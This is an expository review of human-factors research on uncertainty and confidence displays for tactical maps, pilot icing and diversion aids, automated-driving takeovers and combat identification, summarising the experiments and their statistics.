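An object is almost as likely to be just outside the edge of an ellipse as just inside it, even though the edge is drawn as a sharp line. At the edge of a 90% ellipse, the probability per square kilometre is a tenth of that at the centre. Each object has a 10% chance of being outside its ellipse, so with 20 independent tracks, two objects will be outside on average, and the chance that all 20 are inside is only 12%.

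People often assume that the danger ends at such lines. Weather maps show a hurricane's possible path as a widening cone that covers about 66% of the likely tracks. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) cites several studies in which people treated places outside the cone as if they faced no risk. A platoon leader who routes a patrol just outside an ellipse could be making the same mistake.

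The size of the shape is also easy to misread. A storm forecast's cone widens because forecasters know less about later days, but a reader can take it to mean that the storm will grow. On a tactical map, the ellipse around a lorry grows after a drone loses sight of it, though the lorry is no more dangerous. A missile launcher that a drone has just photographed may have a tiny ellipse but be able to hit anything within 20 km. A map that shows both uncertainty and weapon range should use a different kind of line for each, and the uncertainty line should be labelled with the percentage chance that the object is inside it.

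Shading the area in several bands avoids the single edge. In three experiments by Matzen and colleagues, 96, 72 and 80 people imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire. Maps or sentences gave the risk that the fire would reach the cabin, in three, six or nine bands, and small payments made leaving the better choice in the narrow bands from 40% upwards. On maps with wide bands, people were less likely to leave if the cabin was near the outer edge of its band, so they did not treat everything inside a boundary as equally dangerous. People who read a sentence such as "10–40%" could not make that distinction and seemed to act on the upper figure.

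But how the map showed the bands also affected people's decisions. Fewer people left when the map used transparency to show risk, with fainter colour for lower risk. In the first experiment's maps with nine bands, the difference from every other kind of map was significant between 40% and 60%, where people should have left. Orange worked no better than blue. Black lines around the transparent bands raised the number who left slightly, but not significantly. The researchers don't know why transparency had this effect, but faint colour may simply look like a small risk.

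That is a reason to be careful with transparency on tactical maps, even though people used it successfully in the missile game. If aircraft icons fade as identification becomes less certain, the unidentified aircraft that most needs attention may be the hardest to see.

### Sample tracks, animation and dots

Software can also draw a sample of possible outcomes instead of a boundary. For a moving vehicle, it might show 20 tracks chosen at random from its predictions, so that more lines run where the vehicle is more likely to go. This helps most when the possibilities form separate groups. Suppose a lorry has reached a fork and has a 70% chance of taking the left road. An ellipse fitted to its predicted position would cover both roads and be centred in the field between them, where the lorry will almost certainly not be. Of 20 sample tracks, about 14 would follow the left road and about six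 the right.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, cite research in which samples of this kind improved people's judgement of hurricane risk. However, a village that happens to lie under one of the lines may look more threatened than its neighbour, and another random sample could reverse this. A sample may also miss rare outcomes. A route with a 2% chance will be absent from about two out of three samples of 20 tracks.

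Software can also animate the samples, with each frame showing one possible outcome. According to Gardony and colleagues, people estimate probabilities better from these animations, known as hypothetical outcome plots, than from error bars and some other statistical charts. But viewers have to watch for a while to learn how often each outcome appears. Chung and Wark describe a test with maps of urban growth in which people were happier, and more confident in their estimates of uncertainty, with two still pictures side by side than with an animated loop. Other studies they cite also found animation less effective than still displays.

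A dot plot is a static alternative. To show when an enemy column will reach a bridge, a display could place ten dots along a timeline, each standing for a 10% chance. If two dots fall before friendly troops expect to cross, the enemy has about a 20% chance of getting there first. In tests with bus arrival times, such plots improved people's decisions about when to catch the bus. The dot plot also fits the representation match hypothesis, because the question and the plot are both about time.

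Gardony and colleagues combined dots with rapid updating in a virtual-reality experiment. They recruited 36 US soldiers and analysed data from 29. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. A box surrounded the figure, and in some blocks of trials a bar or a row of ten dots above it showed the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy. This estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

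There was little evidence that the bar or the dots changed the overall error rate. When the uniform was an unmixed friendly or enemy pattern, soldiers with only the box were wrong less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly", probably because they were trained to avoid shooting their own side. With the bar or the dots, this caution disappeared for figures that started far away. The error rate for "enemy" answers was 18% with the box alone, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. These estimates are imprecise but worrying. The researchers infer that soldiers trusted the aid more when they could not see the target well. Trusting it more at long range is sensible if it is better than the soldier there, but this aid was least accurate at long range.

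### Many tracks and little time

Most of these experiments showed one object or a few. Kirschenbaum and colleagues used a single vessel, and warn that in crowded coastal waters the areas of uncertainty might overlap and clutter the screen. Twenty of the 90% ellipses in the table above have a total area of about 580 km², nearly six times the area of a map 10 km on each side. Overlap also makes the symbols slower and harder to find.

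The best evidence from a more crowded display comes from air defence. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro and colleagues (2014) tested 22 experienced air traffic operators on a scenario with 119 targets, as Chung and Wark report. The display showed uncertainty to only one of two groups, using semi-transparent circles for each position and line thickness for the accuracy of values such as altitude. That group needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification and identified more targets as hostile or suspect. However, the 2020 paper on time pressure lists this experiment among those in which accuracy did not change, so the higher count may only mean that the display made operators more willing to call a target hostile.

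Under time pressure, people may also avoid areas that a map marks as uncertain. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, participants chose helicopter landing sites in mountainous terrain, and some maps used dots to mark areas where the data were uncertain. Neither the dots nor the time limit changed how often people chose correctly. But when two sites were equally good overall, people tended to choose the more certain one, even though its distance was less favorable. A commander might accept that tradeoff, but it becomes a problem if the more certain option is clearly worse, or if an area looks certain only because nobody has searched it.

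The same paper describes an earlier experiment on evacuation from forest fires, in which people under time pressure judged most accurately when different colours showed the uncertainty. They were less accurate with text, border lines, lightness or transparency. On a tactical map, however, colour often already shows which side an object is on, so it may not be available to show uncertainty.

Hiding the uncertainty until the operator asks for it reduces clutter, but checking targets one at a time is slow. If hovering over a target takes two seconds, checking 50 targets takes 100 seconds, and the operator has to remember the earlier ones to compare them. A single key that shows or hides the uncertainty of every track avoids this. The success of switching in the missile game somewhat supports this approach, although players there chose between whole styles of display. Sound and vibration add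 no clutter to the display, but they can describe only one point at a time, as Chung and Wark note of sound.

Software can also show uncertainty only for the tracks where it affects a decision. If a vehicle's 99% ellipse lies entirely on the far side of a river and the unit's rules depend only on which side the vehicle is on, the operator does not need the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the river, the display should draw it and print the chance that the vehicle is on the near side. The operator can then compare that number with the threshold for acting instead of estimating it from the shape.

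## Confidence displays for pilots

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, meaning that air stops flowing smoothly over the surface, which then produces much less force. The right response depends on which surface has stalled. If the wing stalls, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, normally pushes the tail down, which keeps the nose up. If it stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot usually has to pull back and retract the flaps, because extended flaps push air down onto the tailplane and bring it closer to stalling. A pilot who mistakes one kind of icing for the other can cause a stall or make it worse.

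Pilots have little to go on when they make this diagnosis. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, especially at night, and they look for ice only if they already suspect it. Standard training can also mislead them once icing is under way. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which fewer than half of 40 newly hired airline pilots recovered from the kind of upset that icing causes. They tended to respond as they had learned to for ordinary stalls, applying full power and trying to lose as little height as possible, when they needed to give up height to gain speed.

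Bragg's team was developing a system to infer the effects of ice from how the aircraft flew. A neural network would combine measurements such as speed, angle and the forces on the control surfaces, and a cockpit display would show the result.

### The cost of wrong advice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what such a display should show pilots, in an experiment that Bragg and colleagues summarize. In a moving simulator, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time.

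Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information was most harmful when it came as a command or when the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing condition. A pilot whose status display reads "tailplane ice" still has to work out what to do, and may notice that the diagnosis does not fit the aircraft's behavior. A command removes that step and, with it, the chance to catch the error. Bragg and colleagues suggest commands for emergencies that leave no time to think, and status displays when a wrong action would be very dangerous or the pilot has more time.

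If these stall rates hold for icing encounters in general, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39% of encounters, compared with 30% for pilots without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match the unaided rate. This estimate is rough because pilots might follow a more accurate aid more readily, and so stall more often when it is wrong.

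If a confidence display let pilots recognize every piece of wrong advice, and they then did as well as pilots without an aid, the same figures imply that they would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 30% = 22% of encounters. No real display would work that well, but an imperfect one could still bring the rate well below 39%.

### Confidence that changes during the flight

McGuirl and Sarter tried to capture some of that benefit. They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, this "confidence trend display" showed the current level and how it had changed over time.

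The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the other group had known its overall reliability from the start. Perhaps the other group revised that figure after a few memorable failures, while the confidence display helped its users see the failures as exceptions.

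The display could have reduced stalls by helping pilots choose the right response in the first place, or by helping them give up a wrong one. The second is harder than it sounds, because an aircraft may not recover at once even when the pilot does the right thing. Suppose the correct response brings no visible improvement in the first few seconds 40% of the time, and the wrong response 90% of the time. A pilot follows the aid's diagnosis and nothing improves:

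| What the pilot knew beforehand | Chance that the diagnosis is right, after no improvement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability of 70% | 51% | Barely, keep going |
| Confidence of 60% in this case | 40% | Reverse |
| Confidence of 90% in this case | 80% | Keep going |

A pilot who knows only the system's overall reliability has the same weak reason to persist with a response every time. A confidence figure can justify reversing it quickly in one case and persisting in another. If the figure starts to fall while the pilot is still carrying out the first response, it can also raise doubt before the aircraft's behaviour does.

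It is less clear what the trend contributed. If a confidence figure takes account of all the evidence so far, its history adds nothing. A figure of 70% means the same whether it has fallen from 95% or risen from 50%. The history is useful when the figure lags behind events. The network that Bragg and colleagues tested averaged its inputs over the previous five seconds to reduce noise, and a figure based on such averages would probably keep falling for a while after it began to fall. A trend may also help a pilot who has been looking elsewhere and needs to know whether confidence has dropped since the decision. McGuirl and Sarter compared the whole display with a fixed reliability figure, so their result could be due to the current value alone. Separating the effects of the current value and the trend would require a third group that saw the current value without its history.

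Pilots could also confuse one trend with another. Bragg and colleagues planned one display to show how icing developed over time and another to show the system's own reliability, so a falling line could mean either that icing was easing or that the system was becoming less reliable.

The simulator result also depends on the confidence figure being reliable. Researchers can ensure that in a simulator, but it would have been hard on a real aircraft with the 2002 network. That network estimated how severe the icing was, and its designers still hoped to make it locate the ice. It was extremely accurate in simulated flights, mainly because the simulation included a very accurate model of the forces at the hinges of the control surfaces. Bragg and colleagues warned that such a model might not be available in practice. Turbulence distorted some estimates in real test flights. Long atmospheric waves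 were also a problem, because their downdraughts can slow an aircraft much as ice does. A network that had not been trained on such waves might mistake them for ice with high confidence.

The experiment is good evidence that trained pilots can use a display of changing confidence in a fast, dangerous task. But it covered only one task, and the pilots were instructors, who may be better than most at questioning an instrument. Researchers have since extended the idea to drivers and to target detection. Later work with pilots has mostly concerned other kinds of probability, which raise a problem that the icing aid did not.

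### A low chance of success is not bad advice

If an icing aid displays 60% confidence in its diagnosis, there is a 40% chance that the diagnosis is wrong, but a landing recommended by a planner may still be the best option available even if its estimated chance of success is 60%.

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends where to send an aircraft that cannot land at its destination. It uses factors such as weather, runway length and crosswind to estimate the risk at each runway within 200 nautical miles. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, tested the planner with 12 airline pilots, who each acted as a ground operator diverting six aircraft under time pressure. Depending on the scenario, the planner showed only its recommendation, added the probability of landing on the first attempt (such as 55%), or added both that probability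 and the reasons for it.

For half the aircraft, the best option had at least an 80% chance of success. For the other half, it had between 40% and 65%, and every alternative was worse by the planner's own calculation. The table shows how often pilots looked into other airports:

| | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
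| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Seeing the probability let pilots save their effort for the aircraft in trouble. They also checked the airport's weather report or approach chart in only 28% to 44% of cases, compared with just over 60% without the probability. Adding reasons raised trust further but made almost no difference to how much pilots checked. There was no statistically significant difference in how many recommendations pilots accepted, although the paper's abstract suggests they accepted more when the planner explained more.

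For the high-risk aircraft, the extra searching could not find any option that the planner rated higher. Pilots still rejected its recommendation more often for these aircraft than for the low-risk ones. Sadler and colleagues infer that pilots believed the risk estimates but doubted that the planner had found the best airport. A display could address that doubt by showing the second-best option beside the recommendation, for example "55% here, 45% at the next best runway". The pilot would then know how much the two options differ, and could spend the available time checking one alternative properly.

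The experiment could not show whether the drop in checking was safe. The recommendation was always the planner's best option, and the researchers never made the planner overlook a closed runway or use an old weather report, so there was no way to measure how many bad recommendations pilots would have accepted.

Taylor describes a dogfight display with a similar problem. Software flies the fighter while the pilot does other work, and the pilot can take over at any time. In the pilot's head-mounted display, "W30: 75" means a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. If this falls to 40%, the pilot may be tempted to take over. That would be a mistake if the pilot's own chance were only 25%. Taylor's slides use the same comparison to define overtrust, which occurs when the pilot is the better flyer but believes the software is.

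The project had only early comments from pilots. They found it useful to have an indicator of whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute. A separate assessor estimated it from the software's past performance in similar situations, and Taylor concludes that the estimate probably needs to include the software's own assessment too.

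The software also revised its assessments several times a second, faster than anyone could read them, so the display had to smooth the changes. But smoothing delays the display's response to real changes. If a display averages the last five seconds and the true chance drops suddenly from 80% to 30%, the pilot still sees 55% two and a half seconds later.

### Probabilities on the weather map

Pilots have to plan around storms that will have moved by the time they arrive. The radar pictures on cockpit displays are usually 10 to 15 minutes old, according to *Exploring General Aviation Pilots’ Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather* (Knecht, 2019), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot flying at 120 knots toward a storm 60 nautical miles away needs to know where the storm will be in half an hour.

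To make a probabilistic forecast, forecasters run several weather models, or one model several times with slightly different inputs, and count how many runs put heavy weather at each point on the map. If three runs out of five do, the map shows 60%. As with an ensemble of neural networks, this percentage measures agreement among the runs, so someone has to check how often storms actually occur where the map shows 60%. With five runs, the percentage can change only in steps of 20 points.

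When the runs are combined, the coloured area covers every place where any run predicted a storm, so it is at least as large as the storm in any one run. Knecht cites earlier research suggesting that pilots may steer further away from probabilistic storms simply because they look bigger. A wider detour may be wise, but it should depend on the risk at the edge of the coloured area and the remaining fuel.

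Knecht showed 18 general aviation pilots past radar pictures alone, the same pictures with a single forecast, and the same pictures with a probabilistic forecast. The pilots preferred both forecasts to radar alone and thought the forecasts would keep them safer. They rated the probabilistic forecast slightly safer than the single one, but the difference was not significant, and individual ratings varied widely. These ratings are opinions, and a pilot can feel safe while flying too close to a storm. Experience may be slow to correct that feeling, since a pilot who flies through an area marked 20% should expect an uneventful flight four times out of five.

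*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that estimates the weather risk along a flight path. With the most accurate version, the Brier score of people's risk judgements was 41% lower (lower is better) than without the tool. With a version closer to what current forecasts can do, the improvement was only 7%. People's judgements were also much less well calibrated than the tool, so they did not take full advantage of it. The study calls for similar research with pilots, and for tests of training, before such tools go into cockpits.

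### What regulators ask for

European rules on AI in aviation were still in draft in September 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first proposal on 10 November 2025 (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation.

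EASA wrote in a 2026 summary that users need information to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs", in as much detail as the situation calls for. A confidence figure could supply part of this. In the icing experiment, pilots who had only a statement of the system's overall reliability stalled more often, which is evidence against any argument by a manufacturer that such a statement describes the system's limitations well enough. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI sets out objectives for manufacturers and lists the particular uncertainties of machine learning among the challenges to address. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance.

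Developers are building cockpit aids that deal with uncertainty. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, helps crews compare options and identify what is uncertain about them. The company says the pilot still makes the decisions.

That may not hold for every system the rules will cover. In June 2026, EASA released for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which extends to "advanced automation", where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. When there is no pilot to read it, a low confidence figure can help only if it automatically triggers an action, such as a diversion or a call to a remote operator, and the designers have to choose the threshold for that action before the flight.

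## Uncertainty displays in automated driving

In conditional automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, and the driver can do other things but has to take over when the system asks. The pilots in the icing simulator were already flying the aircraft when they read the confidence display, but a driver who has spent ten minutes reading email doesn't know whether a lorry is coming up in the next lane, and may have only a few seconds to find out. An uncertainty display therefore has to bring the driver's attention back to the road, preferably before the takeover (the moment when the driver resumes control).

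Kunze and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A driver who comes to doubt the system may decide to look up more often, or a cue such as a flash may attract the driver's attention directly. The second can work even on a driver who has no opinion about the system's ability.

### A face and seven bars

Researchers often measure the safety of a takeover by the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 60 metres from a stopped vehicle and travelling at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds.

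In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had people do other tasks in a simulator while an automated system drove. Its reliability was high in one condition and low in the other. Some participants saw a face with an uncertain expression in the instrument panel whenever the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision than those without the face. They also seemed more aware of the situation and better understood that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more.

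The later paper *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) misreports the main result from Beller's team. It describes the times to collision as lower with the face, although it also reports that the face made driving safer. The abstract by Beller's team states that the times increased.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used a row of seven bars, one for each level, instead of a face. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other tasks, but still took over faster than drivers without them. They also trusted the automation less. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, suggest that trust may have been lower because the bars gave no reason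 for the uncertainty. They also cite a 2022 study by Peintner's team in which both bars and percentages lowered trust.

The face may have raised trust because it appeared only in unclear situations, so people felt reassured when it was absent. But a change in average trust does not show whether people trusted the system at the right moments.

Drivers can look away from the road more and still be better prepared for failures if they watch it when failures are more likely. Suppose a driver watches the road 20% of the time, at random moments, and is therefore watching when 20% of failures begin. If a display marks 10% of the journey as doubtful, and 80% of failures begin in that part, the driver could instead watch the road for all of the doubtful part and 11% of the rest. The total would still be about 20%, but the driver would be watching when about 82% of failures begin. If every failure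 began in the part marked as safe, the driver would be watching for only 11% of them.

### A heartbeat in the fog

The most detailed takeover experiment is the fog study by Kunze and colleagues. They represented the car's uncertainty as a heartbeat, because a person's heart beats faster under stress. They chose this over facial expressions because they wanted to show several levels of uncertainty, and people find slight differences between expressions hard to read. An animated pulse with a number beside it ran at 50 beats per minute in clear air, then 80, 110 and 140 as the fog thickened. The screen flashed red for half a second when the rate rose.

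Half of the 34 drivers had this display, and the researchers told all the drivers beforehand that the system could fail. For 20 minutes the car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 mph while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet on the centre console. Visibility varied in four steps between about 1,000 metres and 91 metres. After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, the system prompted the driver to take over, seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so swerving without checking was dangerous.

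| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the traffic, during an earlier pause | 49% | 68% |
| Time to first action after the request | 2.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Effort, rated out of 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in time to first action. The result for the questions about traffic is less certain than the others because the test treated the 136 answers as independent, even though each driver gave four of them.

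The drivers with the display reacted better, probably because they already knew more about what was around them, but they didn't react significantly faster. At 70 mph, they were about 220 metres from the stopped vehicle when the request came, more than twice as far as anyone could see. But a driver who had been watching the road closely could already have known about the car on the right.

Eye tracking supports this explanation. When the fog was thickest, drivers with the display moved about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the gaze of drivers without it did not change significantly. In the researchers' statistical model, each step towards thicker fog lowered trust by about 16 points out of 100 with the display and by less than one point without it. Drivers with the display also solved about 3.6 fewer search tasks per minute with each step. They were therefore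 responding to the different levels and not only to a general warning.

Drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks even in clear air, when nothing was wrong, because they kept checking whether the displayed heart rate had changed. They particularly disliked having to check. However, they did not report more frustration than drivers without the display, and their own heart rates were no higher.

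Drivers without the display could also see the fog if they looked up, so the heartbeat added little information about the weather. It may have prompted drivers to look up, or helped them learn that fog makes the system less reliable, which is not obvious to someone who has never thought about how laser sensors work. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how drivers would respond when the cause of the uncertainty isn't visible, such as a misaligned sensor on a sunny day. A display could be most useful in those cases.

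The display was also more dependable than a real one would be. The researchers calculated the heart rate directly from the visibility, and the only failure came when the rate was at its highest. A real system would sometimes fail at 50 beats per minute and would often show 140 without failing. If only one in a hundred periods at 140 ended in a takeover, drivers might soon stop looking up. The researchers could not test this because every driver had the same 20-minute journey with one takeover.

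### Signals that drivers need not watch

Kunze then tried to keep the benefits without the constant checking. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) describes a display that people can notice without looking straight at it. The display combined a strip of lights on top of the centre console with vibration in the seat. The strip stayed dark when uncertainty was very low, so that there was nothing to monitor. As uncertainty rose, the strip lit up, then grew longer and redder, and at higher levels it pulsed. The seat vibrated when uncertainty went up a level.

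Five design experts criticized an early version of the strip. One objected that a fully red strip at low to moderate uncertainty looked like an emergency, so Kunze reserved full red for the two highest uncertainty levels. Another warned that people might not remember what the colours meant. People still needed an explanation of the revised version beforehand.

Kunze had 24 new participants use both this display and the heartbeat while they searched for targets on a tablet:

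| | Heartbeat | Light strip and seat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to look at the road after uncertainty rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Share of time watching the road, highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% |
| Share of time watching the road, lowest uncertainty | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Search tasks solved per minute, lowest uncertainty | 29.9 | 30.9 |

The average of 7.8 seconds is a serious weakness of the heartbeat, because it is longer than the seven-second warning in the fog experiment. If uncertainty had risen only when the system asked for help, many drivers would not have benefited from the display. The heartbeat helped in the fog partly because it showed the highest level for 40 seconds before the takeover.

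The light strip was just above the tablet, where drivers could see it while they worked, but the heartbeat was in the instrument panel. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the position, the lights or the vibration. A driver holding a phone by the side window might miss the strip but would still feel the seat vibrate. In a later simulator experiment that included takeovers, Kunze found that the new display reduced the effort of monitoring and kept the benefits for trust and driving.

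An uncertainty display close to the driver's line of sight doesn't necessarily help. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) had 215 people watch entertaining videos in a driving simulator while remaining ready to take over. Some saw the car's uncertainty on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view. Others had interruptions, either alone or with the display. The display had negative effects on its own. It seemed to distract drivers, according to *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), a summary by the eye-tracking company Seeing Machines. Interruptions led people to divide their attention between the road and the video, and worked better still when combined with the display.

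This fits the experience with the heartbeat and the light strip. A driver absorbed in a film has no reason to check an uncertainty display, and a driver who does check it is not watching the traffic. Interrupting the film gives the driver a reason to check the display, which may then help explain the interruption. Gerber and colleagues conclude that occasional interruptions may be safer than additional displays, without making the system less usable.

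### Separate figures for steering and speed

A car's confidence can differ between tasks. If snow covers the lane markings, the car may be unable to determine where to steer but may still measure the distance to the car in front accurately. A single overall confidence figure combines the two. Lee and See's idea of specificity suggests that drivers would do better to doubt only the steering. Kunze and colleagues cite a theory that people tend to merge their trust in several aids into one level, so that one unreliable function can make them reject others that work well. Showing a separate confidence figure for each task might prevent this.

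Separate uncertainty indicators for steering and speed give the driver more to read. Kunze tested separate indicators in a simulator and concluded that designers need to consider workload before adding them. A driver with a few seconds to take over both the steering and the brakes may have little use for knowing which one caused the problem. The distinction is more useful earlier, when the driver could put a hand on the wheel and leave the speed to the car.

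Augmented reality could make separate figures easier to read by drawing them over the road. Kunze and colleagues designed markings along the lane for steering and bars across it for speed, and showed them to 46 people in pictures of a driving scene. For each of 11 visual properties, such as size, colour and transparency, participants ranked three versions by urgency. Hue produced the most agreement, scoring 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed on a scale where 1 means that everyone gave the same ranking. Pattern coarseness scored only 0.52 for speed, and the position of the lane markings scored only 0.57 for steering.

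The researchers asked about urgency because people in a pilot study had struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability. The result shows that people agree on which colour is more urgent, but not that they would take the colour to mean how likely the steering is to fail. Urgency may be enough to get someone to look up. The difference between urgency and likelihood of failure matters more when a driver is deciding whether to leave the steering to the car on a snowy road.

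Markings that fade as uncertainty rises would be a poor choice on a windscreen, as on a tactical map, because they would be faintest when the driver most needs to notice them.

### Predictions drawn on the road

In more recent studies, displays show the software's predictions, such as the path of another car, so that people can compare them with what they see. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) drew the automated car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles. The lines turned from blue to red further ahead, as the prediction became less certain.

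In an initial online study, 280 people each watched a two-minute simulated ride. Twelve groups saw paths with different combinations of shape, colour and transparency, and another group saw no paths. Overall, none of the designs differed significantly from having no paths on trust, perceived safety or mental workload. With only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed small effects. The researchers chose coloured lines for their next study, mainly because of earlier research and because transparency had made the ride harder to understand.

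That study used almost seven minutes of real street footage and real prediction software. The 238 participants saw the car's own path, other vehicles' paths, both or neither. Those who saw the car's own path rated their trust at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for those who did not. However, a test comparing all four groups at once found no significant difference.

The paths also changed people's opinion of the driving. People who saw no paths rated the car's steering 5.1 out of 7, while those who saw other vehicles' paths rated it about 6.0. The driving was the same in every video, and one of the researchers had done it by hand. Displaying a machine's predictions can therefore make the machine seem more capable even when it performs no better.

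The display also drew only the most likely path for each vehicle, to avoid clutter, although the software predicted six possible paths and gave each a probability. A single line can hide alternatives that are more probable together, just as icons showing only the most likely type could in the missile game. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether such displays calibrate trust would require comparing systems with different levels of ability.

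### Use over several days

Drivers would use these displays every day, but most experiments last less than an hour. Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people six eight-minute videos of city rides, one each morning and evening for three days. Software coloured the vehicles, people and traffic signs it recognized, and icons above pedestrians showed whether they were predicted to cross. The videos gave no confidence figure, and uncertainty appeared as mistakes, such as missed people or icons that kept changing.

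Average trust rose from 3.4 out of 5 on the first day to 3.9 on the third, and perceived safety also rose. Mental workload and situational awareness did not change. The researchers see the rise in trust as a benefit of repeated exposure to the display. But every participant saw the overlays, so the study doesn't show whether they caused the rise. Trust might have risen just as much after six accident-free rides without them.

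The rise also does not show that trust became more accurate. The same software produced the overlays on all three days, so the system did not become more capable. People may have started with too little trust and corrected it, or they may have got used to the mistakes. Of the 25 people who wrote comments, ten said that wrong overlays undermined their trust. One had noticed the software label a statue as a person. Some complained of worse detection in the dark, yet average trust was slightly higher after evening rides than after morning ones. The evening ride always came second, so familiarity may have hidden any effect of the darkness.

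The study also provides no evidence about takeovers, because the participants were passengers in a car that was supposed to need no help. For drivers who have to take over, the evidence on long-term use is unclear. Kunze and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study by Large's team as evidence that people who monitor an uncertainty display for a long time begin to miss changes. But Jansen and colleagues write that what appears to be the same study, which ran for five days, did not examine uncertainty displays. They report that trust stayed stable.

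### Attention and judgement

Better attention could explain most of the safety benefit in these experiments. In the fog study, a flash and the words "look up" 40 seconds before the takeover might have produced the same safety margin without telling drivers anything about the system's ability. The success of interruptions in the study by Gerber and colleagues makes this more plausible.

There is also some evidence that drivers' judgement improved. The drivers in the fog lowered their trust and did less of the side task with each step in the heart rate, which a single alarm could not have made them do. Helldin's drivers looked away for longer and still took over faster, as one would expect if they had learned when it was safe to look away. The windscreen studies provide weaker evidence because they measured how much people trusted the car without varying how much trust it deserved.

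An experiment could separate the two by giving one group the heartbeat and another a flash at the same moments, with no indication of level. It would need to include failures in clear air, where only the display could reveal the problem, and some failures at 50 beats per minute. If the heartbeat group did no better than the flash group, the flash would be preferable because it is simpler and drivers would not have to monitor it.

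The answer also affects when a display should appear. A light, a vibration or an interruption works best when the driver needs to look up within seconds. Judgement matters more before the driver looks away, for example when deciding whether to start a film or keep watching the road. A forecast that the next ten miles are likely to be difficult for the car would help with that decision, and the driver could read it while still paying attention.

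## Reliability information in target detection and combat identification

A soldier aiming at a figure in a doorway has to decide whether it is an enemy or a friend. The soldier is already looking at the figure, so an aid that identifies it affects the soldier's judgement more than attention. An analyst searching a radar image faces a similar choice between target and clutter. Both may have an aid that is sometimes wrong. A soldier who follows it too readily may kill a friend, and one who ignores it may let an enemy fire first.

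### Why "unknown" is less reliable than "friend"

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an aid for identifying friendly soldiers. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal towards a person. If that person is a friendly soldier with a working helmet transponder, the transponder sends a reply. If no reply comes, the aid can report only that the person is unknown.

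A "friend" reply is strong evidence because only a working transponder can produce one, though an enemy could capture a transponder. "Unknown" fits an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. How often an "unknown" is an enemy depends on who is in the area. If a patrol meets 50 friends, 40 enemies and 10 civilians, and one friend in ten has no working transponder, the aid reports "friend" 45 times, all correctly, and "unknown" 55 times. Of those 55, 40 are enemies, or 73%. In a town where the patrol meets 50 friends, 5 enemies and 45 civilians, the aid works just as well and again reports "unknown" 55 times, but only 5 of those, or 9%, are enemies.

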